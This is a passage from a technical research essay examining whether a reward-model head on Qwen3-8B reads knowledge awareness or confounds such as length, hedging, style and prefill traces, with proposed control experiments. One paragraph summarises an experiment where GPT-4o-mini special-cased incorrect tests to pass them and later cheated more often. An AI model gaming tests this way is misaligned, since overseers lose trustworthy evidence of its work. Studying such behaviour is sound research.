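| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at scoring the correct solution higher until that solution was lengthened. The four newer models often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. Length can evidently raise or lower a score, depending on the training data.

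Hedging had a more consistent effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer and left the answer unchanged. When they did this to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. All five models also tended to prefer a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Qwen3-8B preferred the hedged version in only 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the dataset.

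To reduce these biases, Fein and colleagues removed a direction from the hidden state. They averaged the hidden states of, say, hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers and scaled the result to length 1. They then subtracted the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along this direction $p$. With a linear head, this gives the score

$$w\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big)=\big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h.$$

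The right-hand side shows that removing a direction from the hidden state is the same as removing it from the head's weights. The two-by-two analysis showed that label reversal already pushes kalomaze's weights towards being perpendicular to the average difference between plain answers and hedges. Fein and colleagues' method would therefore probably change those weights little and leave the interaction in place.

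The preferences that remained in their own models are some of the best evidence for kalomaze's interpretation. Before the removal, the Qwen3-8B reward model preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one almost regardless of whether it could identify the correct answer. Afterwards, its preference depended more on whether it could. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, it preferred the direct version in 69.6% of cases when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly and in 49.7% when it had not. On PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are deliberately plausible, the figures were 72.0% and 32.4%. The score from a reward model built on Qwen3-8B can thus reflect both the wording of an answer and something related to whether the model knows the answer. But the gap between the two cases ranged from 6 to 40 points across four datasets, a tendency that falls far short of perfect separation.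 Skywork had also trained the model on millions of preference pairs, whereas kalomaze trained only a head.

Fein and colleagues found a weaker effect of style that they couldn't attribute to one feature. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given text, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, so reward models seem to favour the style of some language models over others. They class this as a bias that a single direction doesn't capture. All of kalomaze's completions come from Qwen3-8B, but the model is told in the note to write like someone else.

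In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) show how much style can affect a reward model's accuracy when the content stays the same. They trained a reward model on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents every correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The reward model was right in 87.6% of comparisons when the correct response had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect response had the richer style. On maths, accuracy fell from 88.7% in the first case to 21.4% in the last.

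However, style made little difference on prompts that a model should refuse. Accuracy was 99.1% when style favoured the refusal and 96.9% when it favoured the harmful answer. A refusal differs so much in content from an answer that a reward model can tell them apart without using length. A hedge and a confident biography also differ this much, so kalomaze's head may not have needed length to separate them.

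Formatting seems to matter less than length in these data. Wang and colleagues tried to make the reward model depend less on style by weighting each training pair and retraining the model on the weighted pairs. The weights were lower where the chosen response was longer (a correlation of −0.23) and slightly lower where it had more bullet points (−0.07). The correlation with bullet points disappeared among the 17,029 pairs whose lengths differed by fewer than 30 words, so bullet points had mostly been a sign of longer text.

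As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also reweighted the pairs by length alone. This overcorrected, and the reward model did better when style favored the wrong answer than when it favored the right one. It also reduced performance on a second benchmark much more than the useful weights did. So the useful weights weren't just a penalty for length.

Tone is difficult to isolate even when researchers try. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained reward models to prefer harmful advice and tested whether this preference spread to other subjects. They matched the harmful and sound responses for length and hedging, and generated them separately so that the model writing them would not make their styles contrast. As a control, they trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite answer was labelled as chosen.

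The polite answers were also less specific. In the example Puri and Prakash print, the rejected answer names possible causes of a headache and hedges more, with phrases such as "in many cases". After this training, the Llama-based reward model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of 799 test pairs, up from none. Puri and Prakash suggest this may be because the harmful responses were also more reassuring. Unlike kalomaze, they retrained the language model along with the head, so the effect may not be the same size in kalomaze's model. But a label meant to mark politeness also marked vagueness, and kalomaze's note changes many more things at once.

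### When length is a consequence of ignorance

If a model writes longer answers because it doesn't know the facts, then length is evidence of ignorance, and a detector that treats length as a mere nuisance discards that evidence. *The Illusion of Progress* implies that length is such evidence, because it explains that models elaborate on their errors.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, provide a way to examine it. They measured how concentrated a model's probabilities are when it chooses the first meaningful token of its answer. With $\tilde p_i$ for the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, the confidence is

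$$\phi = 1-\frac{-\sum_i \tilde p_i\log\tilde p_i}{\log 100}.$$

$\phi$ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets of 1,000 questions each, $\phi$ predicted correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.820. Measuring agreement in meaning among ten additional answers gave 0.793.

The model computes $\phi$ before it has written the rest of the answer, so the answer's eventual length can't have influenced it. Yet lower confidence went with longer answers. Gabriel and Wang asked whether correctness explains this, using the partial correlation between confidence and length with correctness held fixed. If $r_{\phi L}$ is the correlation between confidence and length, and $r_{\phi C}$ and $r_{LC}$ are their correlations with correctness, the partial correlation is

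$$\frac{r_{\phi L}-r_{\phi C}\,r_{LC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{\phi C}^2)(1-r_{LC}^2)}}.$$

It is zero when confidence and length are related only through their links with correctness.

| Dataset and model | Correlation with length | With correctness held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.23 | −0.18 |
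| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | −0.11 | −0.05 |

On PopQA, which asks about named entities, the correlation nearly vanishes. A researcher who saw only the first column might mistake part of the signal for a length effect and correct for it, when length was only a proxy for wrong answers. On TriviaQA, most of the correlation remains for Llama and Mistral. Some of it could still reflect knowledge, because correctness is only a rough measure of what the model knows, since a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Gabriel and Wang treat the remaining correlation as a limitation of their method, and they tested only short answers.

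In one of Fein and colleagues' experiments, removing a bias also removed useful information from two reward models. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred on the correct answer and its ability to identify that answer. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen3-8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10 in the two models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing only half of the component along each direction avoided the loss in both Llama-based models.

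The reweighting by Wang and colleagues did similar damage, on pairs that resemble kalomaze's. Accuracy on RM-Bench's safety prompts that a model should answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2% in the comparisons where the correct response had the richer style. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The longer response was also the better one in those pairs, so training that discouraged length also discouraged answering.

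But the objection is weaker for kalomaze's data than for these studies. Both completions in a pair come from the same model and concern the same person, so Qwen3-8B's knowledge is the same for both. When it writes a short denial about a famous physicist, it is following the note, and it still knows plenty about her. So ignorance can't explain why one completion in a pair is longer than the other. It could only make that difference larger or smaller in one group than in the other, for example if confabulations run longer than true answers.

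### Length under reversed labels

Because of the label reversal, a head that simply favoured longer completions, or shorter ones, would rank one of the two groups backwards.

A preference for medium length could do better. Take these average lengths, which are made up:

| Question about | Plain answer | Hedge | Sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real researcher | 200 words (chosen) | 40 words (rejected) | 240 |
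| An invented researcher | 350 words (rejected) | 80 words (chosen) | 430 |

A scorer that prefers the completion closer to 150 words ranks both rows correctly. When one completion is above 150 words and the other below, the scorer prefers the longer one if their combined length is under 300 words. It therefore works whenever pairs about invented people are consistently longer in total than pairs about real ones. That could happen, since the detailed questions might lead to longer confabulations and more careful denials.

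This rule would rarely reach 100%, though, because that requires almost no overlap between the two groups. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of a single answer distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.7. For the rule to work, Qwen3-8B's hidden state would also have to represent medium length in a form that a linear head can read.

A more likely route combines length with a cue from the question, such as a familiar name or a detailed premise. The head could favour long answers when the name is familiar and short ones when it is not. This rule ranks both groups correctly even if lengths vary a lot, as long as plain answers are always longer than hedges. Formatting or a chatty tone could replace length in the same rule. kalomaze's labels can't show whether the head uses one of these rules or responds to the claim of ignorance, because the note changes length,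 formatting, tone and the claim together.

The versions do differ on completions that may be rare in kalomaze's data. A head that combines familiarity with length would give a high score to a one-sentence fabrication about a nonexistent physicist, and a low score to a long, careful explanation of why she probably doesn't exist.

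## Does the removed prefill leave a trace in the answers?

Deleting kalomaze's note from the training data doesn't remove its effects on the completion, which is still short and conversational and still contains the denial that the note was written to produce. Without the note, that denial can also be an unlikely answer, because Qwen3-8B would seldom claim never to have heard of a famous physicist. The denial's likelihood depends on the question, so it can differ between real and invented people even if the denials are worded identically.

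The deletion does close off one route. When Qwen3-8B processes a completion again without the note, it computes every hidden state afresh from the question and the completion. The note can then affect the score only through the words it led the model to write. (If kalomaze had saved the hidden states while the model was writing, they would still depend on the note, but the post describes a scorer that gets only the completion text.)

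### Traces in the text

The simplest possible trace is a formatting error. In the post, the note ends with the label "Assistant:", and the completion seems to start right after the colon. Tokenisers usually assign a word a different token when a space precedes it. If the prefilled completions kept a leading space and the plain ones had none, the first token would distinguish them.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Their evaluation software inserted hidden formatting tags into messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags when judging who had written the messages, and its judgments changed substantially once the tags were removed. In kalomaze's data, label reversal would stop a head from using such a mark by itself, but the head could still combine the mark with a familiar name, just as it could combine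 length with a name.

An instruction can also leave traces after someone has filtered out the behaviour it asked for. In *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a LessWrong post, the experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with an incorrect test. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones, and it cheated this way 28% of the time. The experimenters kept 146 completions with honest solutions, deleted the system prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on them. It then cheated significantly more often on new problems than before training. When they trained it on honest solutions with the system prompt left in, it cheated less.

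The trace was partly visible in the text, because the completions included the model's reasoning and 32% of them stated an intention to pass the tests. The same data also led other OpenAI models to cheat more than ordinary training did, so the effect wasn't limited to GPT-4o-mini. kalomaze's completions contain no such reasoning, which removes one likely way for the prefill to leave a trace. But kalomaze had no reason to filter out the denials, because the note was meant to produce them.

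*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the same effect to train a model. The method generates completions from prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as though they answered prompts that permit it. This works only because the completions keep some trace of the original prompt.

### How models react to their own text

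A subtler trace is that a false denial is improbable after the question alone. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprise of the token that actually comes next is

$$S = -\log P(\text{token}),$$

which is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. The unit is the nat. The entropy $H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$ is the average surprise to expect from the model's own probabilities, and it is zero when the model is certain of the next token.

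Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how entropy depends on who wrote the preceding text. In post-trained models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants, they report 3 to 4 times lower entropy on the model's own text than on other text. The median for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages, where 1.74 nats is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice between six tokens. But web pages also differ from chat answers in format and subject, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of authorship.

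Swapping answers between models is a better test. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each model processed all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model wrote more predictable text, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had no post-training, did not show a similar drop in entropy on text from its post-trained version.

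Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to surprise. They took a fixed context, appended one more token and measured how the entropy changed from $H$ to $H'$. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most expected to quite unlikely ones, and the results roughly followed a line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

If a token is more surprising than expected ($S > H$), the model becomes less certain about what comes next. The slope $a$ was similar in every condition. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format, so in a chat the model becomes more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

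They also looked for a representation of surprise inside Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped its hidden states by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve. Steering the model towards the high-surprise end raised the entropy of its output, and steering it towards the low-surprise end lowered it, so the model uses this signal. A representation of entropy itself was just as easy to find, but steering along it changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats across a range of 0.93.

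A head can use the signal as long as it is readable. The surprise of the last token alone would help little, since that token is often a full stop. Asvin G. and Lindsey found similar curves for running averages of surprise, which could carry information about earlier words, though how far back depends on how quickly the average fades. If each new token multiplies the weight of the older ones by 0.9, a surprising first word keeps only 0.2% of its weight 60 tokens later. Attention could still bring the information forward, but a head near the start of the completion would have much easier access to it than one at the end.

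### The model's own words after a different question

Unlike in the swap experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote all of kalomaze's completions, so the contrast in kalomaze's data is between text the model wrote for this context and text it wrote for another.

Asvin G. and Lindsey have an experiment closer to this. They asked a model to describe haggis, saved the first few words of its answer, and placed them at the start of its answer to a vaguer request, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Without those words, the post-trained model tended to choose the same few foods, so "Haggis is" differed from what it would have written. In all eight subjects tested, its entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher after the vague request than after the specific one. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the figure and the rest of the argument support this version.) The base model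 showed the opposite pattern. A model's own words can therefore affect its later computation differently when they follow a question that would not have produced them.

Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B had higher entropy when it wrote under one assigned persona and processed the text under another than when the two personas matched. kalomaze's note specifies the voice of a Stack Exchange commenter, and deleting the note creates this kind of mismatch. But the mismatch is probably about the same for real and invented people, so label reversal should largely cancel it.

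Models can also report a prefill when asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B answer a vague question and then judge whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. In five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the model's stored information about the vague question with information from a specific question that matched the prefill, the probability dropped to 0.16 or less. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar process, in which models compare the text with their earlier intentions.

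The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to make this comparison only when it has to report the result. Nobody asks Qwen3-8B for such a report while the head is scoring a completion, so the hidden state that the head uses probably doesn't contain the result. Surprise is a better candidate for the trace because the model registers it while processing the text.

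### What follows for an 8-billion-parameter model

The advantage for a model's own text grows with the model's size. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared two or three models in each of four size classes. The gap in entropy between a model's own answers and those of other models was near zero at about 2 billion parameters. It grew with each class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The class around 8 billion included Qwen2.5 7B, which is one generation older than Qwen3-8B.

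A small positive gap is therefore a reasonable guess for Qwen3-8B, although the tests used only 20 simple questions and Qwen3-8B was trained differently. We can't infer from the size of the gap how strongly the model would react to a false denial, because another assistant's account of the French Revolution is fairly close to what Qwen3-8B would write, unlike a claim never to have heard of Marie Curie. The link between surprise and entropy also appeared in the base version of Llama, which did not favour its own text, so a smaller model might register surprise without recognising its own writing. But the search for a surprise signal in the hidden states and the steering test both used 70-billion-parameter models, so we don't know whether a linear head could read surprise from Qwen3-8B.

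Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, provide evidence from a model of the right size, Llama 3 8B. They showed it two texts and asked which one it had written. It did well at first, partly because its own texts were longer. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own writing from a human's, but mostly not from other AI models'. When it was shown one text at a time and asked if it had written it, "yes" was more probable for its own text than for the human one in 52% to 66% of cases (chance is 50%).

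On average, the 8-billion-parameter model also assigned much higher probabilities to its own texts than to the human texts. Yet its stated judgments hardly followed this difference, and they would often have been more accurate if based on the probabilities alone. A trained head might make better use of this information, if the hidden state keeps it.

### When models notice inserted text

Wang and colleagues tested how often models detect text that someone else has inserted into their output. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model chose the same option in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation, and asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own.

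Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those at the start of an answer and 9% of those in an earlier turn. It never flagged text that had not been inserted. The 35% is particularly relevant to kalomaze's data, because Opus 4.5 had written the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for a given option, and the later conversation omitted that instruction. Evidently, the model could sometimes tell that the text was not a natural answer even though it had written the words.

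Style explains much of the detection. The odds of detection were 4.73 times as high when another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, but only 1.74 times as high when the text argued against the model's preferred option instead of for it. If the chance of detection started at 20%, rephrasing would raise it to 54% and the opposing argument would raise it to 30%. Wang and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 five of its ordinary answers to imitate when writing the insertions. Detection fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Imitation removed most of the difference in style between the model's instructed writing and its normal answers.

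The inserted text was still in the conversation when the models judged it, whereas kalomaze deleted the note and kept only what followed, so detection rates from one set-up don't apply to the other. Open-weight models detected almost nothing. Qwen3-Coder, a relative of Qwen3-8B, flagged only 0.1% of insertions even after a rewrite in pirate dialect.

Still, a Qwen model's output can depend on an inserted mismatch that the model doesn't report. Qwen3-Coder moved away from inserted positions much more often when they conflicted with its usual choice (odds ratio 7.91). This may simply reflect its ordinary preference, but the output still depended on the mismatch. A false denial is a mismatch in both content and style.

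### Surprise under reversed labels

Surprise has a direct connection to the ideal Bradley-Terry score, the log density ratio of chosen to rejected completions. In kalomaze's data, the procedures behind the two sets differ mainly in whether the note was present. Let $S_{\text{without}}$ be the total surprise of a completion after the question alone, and $S_{\text{with}}$ its total surprise after the question and the note. If kalomaze sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, the ideal score is

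$$\text{real: } S_{\text{with}}-S_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{invented: } S_{\text{without}}-S_{\text{with}},$$

plus a constant for each prompt. The head never sees the note, so it would have to estimate $S_{\text{with}}$ from the text, but Qwen3-8B computes the token probabilities behind $S_{\text{without}}$ whenever it processes the completion.

The difference in surprise between chosen and rejected answers has opposite signs in the two groups because the labels are reversed, so a head can't separate the answers by surprise alone. The model normally writes plain answers, so a head that gave unsurprising text higher scores would tend to score plain answers higher for invented people too, where they are the rejected confabulations.

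Surprise becomes useful if a denial is more surprising about a famous person than about an unknown one. Suppose that without the note Qwen3-8B denies knowing a famous researcher once in 10,000 answers, and an invented one in 30% of answers. The second figure fits kalomaze's remark that the model confabulates a majority of the time, but both are assumptions. The surprise of getting a denial at all is then 9.2 nats for the famous researcher and 1.2 nats for the invented one. A head could subtract this surprise and add a fixed bonus of, say, 5 for any hedge:

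| Completion | Surprise | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, plain (chosen) | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Real, hedge (rejected) | 9.2 | 5 | −4.2 |
| Invented, plain (rejected) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Invented, hedge (chosen) | 1.2 | 5 | 3.8 |

This head ranks both groups correctly, as would a head with any bonus between about 0.8 and 9.2. It only adds two cues, because surprise already depends on the combination of question and completion. Adding these cues is simpler for a linear head than multiplying familiarity by style, provided the hidden state represents surprise in a form the head can read.

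kalomaze gives no surprise figures and no rate of spontaneous denials for real researchers, so nobody has shown that the two groups differ in this way. They very probably do. Qwen3-8B often abstained on the invented entities that Jung and Gonen tested, and it presumably almost never denies knowing the most famous scientists.

The reason for that difference makes it hard to separate artefact from signal. Qwen3-8B would assign a low probability to a denial about Curie because something in the model favours answering questions about her. In the models that Ferrando and colleagues and Anthropic studied, features for known and unknown entities help control whether the model answers or declines. If Qwen3-8B works similarly, the improbability of a denial indirectly reflects those features. It would also vary with what the model knows, as a genuine measure of knowledge should.

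Plain answers could carry a similar signal. A model that recalls Curie's birthplace puts nearly all its probability on Warsaw. When it makes up a birthplace for a nonexistent physicist, it may spread its probability over many cities, so whichever one it writes will have a lower probability. Gabriel and Wang found that confidence at the first meaningful token predicts correctness, which is consistent with this. A reward head that penalised low-probability tokens would then score confabulations below recalled facts, using information that depends on what the model knows.

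But surprise measures how unlikely the model was to write an answer, and knowledge is only one influence on that. A developer might train a model to deny knowing private individuals whose details it can recall, and those false denials would have low surprise. Detailed questions that presume a person exists can make a denial less likely even when the model knows nothing about them. An honest denial about the photographer with the familiar name could also be surprising, and would then get a low score.

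## Which changes to the data would tell the explanations apart?

A head has to combine a cue about the person with a cue about the completion to rank both of kalomaze's groups correctly. The cue about the person could come from recall, familiarity or the wording of the question. The cue about the completion could come from the claim of ignorance, length and style, or traces of the note. An experimenter can change one of these sources in the data, leave the others alone, and see whether the head still ranks the pairs correctly.

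The table shows what each explanation predicts for seven such tests. "Holds" means accuracy stays near its earlier level, "falls" means it drops towards 50%, and a dash means the explanation makes no prediction. Overfitting has no column because a test on new researchers, with shuffled labels for comparison, already checks for it.

| Test | Knowledge awareness | Familiarity | Question wording | Length and style | Prefill trace |
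|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that get only text | – | – | The question, without the name, reveals the group | Length or formatting reveals the hedge | Stock phrases reveal the note |
| Equal lengths | Holds | Holds | Holds | Falls if the cue is length | Holds |
| One style for every completion | Holds | Holds | Holds | Falls | Falls if the trace is in the wording |
| Spontaneous hedges | Holds | Holds | Holds | Falls if they are written differently | Falls |
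| One question template | Holds | Holds | Falls | – | – |
| Same completions, swapped name | Preference reverses | Preference reverses | Preference stays | – | Reverses if the trace is surprise |
| Middling fame, labelled by recall | Holds | Falls | Falls | – | Holds if the trace is surprise |

In each test, the original head's accuracy on the altered pairs shows which cues it uses. The experimenter can also train a new head on the altered pairs, and its accuracy shows what information a linear function could extract from Qwen3-8B's hidden states if trained to do so.

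### Classifiers that get only the text

The easiest test is to train simple classifiers on the length, formatting or word counts of the completions, without using Qwen3-8B. The pairs and the split of researchers into training and test sets stay the same. If one of these classifiers ranks 98% of new pairs correctly, the hidden states can add at most two percentage points, and the head's 100% is hardly evidence that it uses anything beyond the text, though it might. If none of them ranks more than 60% correctly, those features can't explain the 100%, although features that the experimenter left out still could.

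Label reversal makes this test easy to run badly, because the classifier has to combine the question with the completion instead of rating each separately. One way is to guess from the question whether the person is real, then choose the longer completion if the guess is "real" and the shorter one otherwise. Let $p$ be the chance that the guess is right and $q$ the chance that the plain answer is longer. If the two are independent, the rule ranks this share of pairs correctly:

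$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

With $p$ at 95% and $q$ at 99%, that is 94%.

The experimenter should also replace every name with a placeholder before training these classifiers. Recall and familiarity then help little, so a high $p$ would show that the rest of the question reveals the group. (Masking isn't perfect, since a question about X-ray images of DNA still points to Rosalind Franklin.) It matters less if word counts can be used to separate hedges from plain answers, because "I'm not aware of" is itself the claim of ignorance, and any reader of the completion should notice it.

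*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style alone could separate pairs that, like kalomaze's, are labelled by how a model produced them. For each of 2,830 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed a list of what the user cared about and another that deliberately avoided it. One classifier used the frequencies of 150 function words, and another used five measures of style, including token count, sentence length and punctuation. They were 61% to 65% accurate across three subject areas, and Ma and colleagues conclude that style offers no reliable shortcut.

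A style baseline of 65% leaves much less to explain in a score of 68% than in kalomaze's 100%. The six reward models that Ma and colleagues checked for reliance on style ranked only 60% to 68% of pairs correctly. If the style classifiers judged single responses, their 65% corresponds to about 71% on pairs (assuming the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width), which is better than any of the six. But the classifiers had the advantage of training on this dataset, so the reward models may not have used style at all. Style can't account for the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, which chose the right response in 98% to 99% of pairs when it had the user's list.

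A crude text baseline can beat a linear probe on hidden states. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied models that operate software tools and fill in details the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. One of their detectors, which closely resembles kalomaze's head, is a linear classifier on the frozen hidden states of Qwen3-4B, taken at one layer and the last token of the model's instruction to the tool. Its AUROC for made-up details was 0.782 on tasks like those in training and 0.616 on tasks from another collection. Checking whether a value appears anywhere in the conversation gave 0.670 and 0.731, so this string search beat the probe on the new tasks, although 57% of the made-up values also appeared in the conversation.

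### Length and style

The length test needs plain answers and hedges of equal length, with the questions, names and claims unchanged. It may be impossible to select such pairs from the existing data, because if plain answers average 250 words and hedges 60, as guessed earlier, hardly any pairs would match. Qwen3-8B would then have to write new completions of, say, 80 words each.

If the head still ranks pairs correctly when the plain answer and the hedge are the same length, it doesn't need length to separate them. If its accuracy falls, length is the likely explanation, but the edits also change the content. Cutting a biography to 80 words removes facts, and stretching a hedge adds speculation or leaked knowledge. A stronger test makes the hedges longer than the plain answers. A head that relies on length would then rank most pairs backwards, whereas a head that is just unreliable on unusual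 texts would score near 50%.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, controlled for length in two ways. In one of their tests, a reward model scores two continuations of a sentence, one stereotypical and one unrelated to the context. The unrelated ones were shorter, at 6.6 words against 8.4, so a preference for the stereotypical ones could have been a preference for length. They first fitted a regression,

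$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{len}},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model prefers one of the two continuations and $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in tokens. The constant $\beta_0$ gives the preference at equal length. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork preferred the stereotypical continuation in 87% of pairs, and the estimate at equal length was also 87%. They then replaced each unrelated sentence with another unrelated one of almost exactly the right length, and the figure rose to 90%. Length made little difference for the other four reward models either.

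The reward models did prefer longer texts in another test, where they had to choose the more pleasant of two situations. Each extra token raised a text's odds of being chosen by about 7% to 15%. Yet accuracy at equal length was within three percentage points of raw accuracy, because the two texts were already almost equally long. A head's accuracy can therefore fail to reveal a length bias when the texts in each pair are similar in length.

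The same regression would fail on kalomaze's data for two reasons. At 100% accuracy there are no errors to explain, so the experimenter has to model the score gap instead of the ranking. And a head that favours long answers about real people and short ones about invented people has no overall preference for length, so a single coefficient would come out near zero. The two groups need separate slopes:

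$$M = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + k\,(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 L).$$

Here $M$ is the plain answer's score minus the hedge's, $L$ is the difference in their lengths, and $k$ is $+1$ for real people and $-1$ for invented ones. The coefficient $\gamma_1$ measures how strongly the head's score depends on length in opposite directions for the two groups, and $\gamma_0$ is the separation that would remain at equal length. If plain answers are 190 words longer on average, a slope of 0.009 per word is enough to produce the whole published margin for real researchers. If $L$ is never close to zero in the data, the estimate of $\gamma_0$ is an extrapolation, and only matched pairs can test it.

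When lengths overlap more, sorting the examples into bands by length is simpler. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did this for their main detector, an adapter that runs alongside the frozen model and names the detail the model made up. They split the model's instructions to its tools into four bands by length, with equal numbers in each. The share with errors rose from 45% in the shortest band to 70% in the longest, so length was a usable clue. Within the bands, where length could help much less, the AUROC was still between 0.955 and 0.980. However, the top band runs from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still matter a good deal within it. Among the longest tenth of all examples the AUROC was 0.865, but this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 examples.

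Matching lengths leaves differences in tone and formatting. To remove them, the experimenter can have another model rewrite every completion in one neutral style, keeping its claims and length. If the head stays accurate, it doesn't depend on the original style or on any trace of the note in the wording. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the rewriting model may recognise a famous name and soften a false denial, or correct a confabulation. Masking the names during rewriting would reduce this risk. The experimenter should also retrain the style classifiers on the new texts to check that the stylistic difference is gone.

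Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite all their responses, and the accuracy of the six reward models changed by −2.1 to +0.8 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the reward models respond to meaning. To check the rewriting, they showed that chosen and rejected responses shared fewer words afterwards. This shows that the wording changed, but the two sets could still differ in style as much as before. It is also unclear why one 8-billion-parameter reward model averages 68.5% in their main results but starts at 62.0% in the rewriting test, a gap about three times the largest change.

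An experimenter can give the wrong response the richer style instead of removing style differences. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind, covering nearly 40 reward models. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct response and one with errors. Each response came in three styles, from short to detailed and formatted, which gave nine comparisons per prompt. The best reward model preferred the correct response in 89.0% of comparisons when that response had the richer style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong response had the richer style. Another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to the wrong sentence with an extra clause at the end.

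For kalomaze's data, the equivalent is to write long and short versions of both the hedges and the plain answers about the same people. RM-Bench's safety prompts have reversed labels like kalomaze's. Refusals are right for harmful requests and wrong for harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Detailed chosen responses to these prompts average 172 tokens and rejected ones 183. But refusals appear on both sides, so even a large difference in length between refusals and answers would partly cancel in those averages. Average lengths for kalomaze's chosen and rejected completions would be just as uninformative unless they were given separately for the four kinds of completion.

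### Hedges that the model writes without a note

Even a neutral rewrite of a hedge contains text that Qwen3-8B might not have generated from the question alone. For questions about invented people, the experimenter can avoid this by sampling many completions without the note, then labeling the hedges as chosen and the confabulations as rejected. Both kinds of answer then come from the same question and sampling settings. If Qwen3-8B hedges 30% of the time, 64 completions would include about 19 hedges and 45 confabulations.

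If the head ranks these pairs correctly, its success with invented people doesn't depend on the note. If it fails, it may have relied on a trace of the note or just on the chatty tone the note asked for, since spontaneous hedges are probably longer and more formal. Rewriting both kinds in one style would help tell these apart. The experimenter should compare only completions to the same question, because the questions that provoke the most hedges probably have the least plausible premises.

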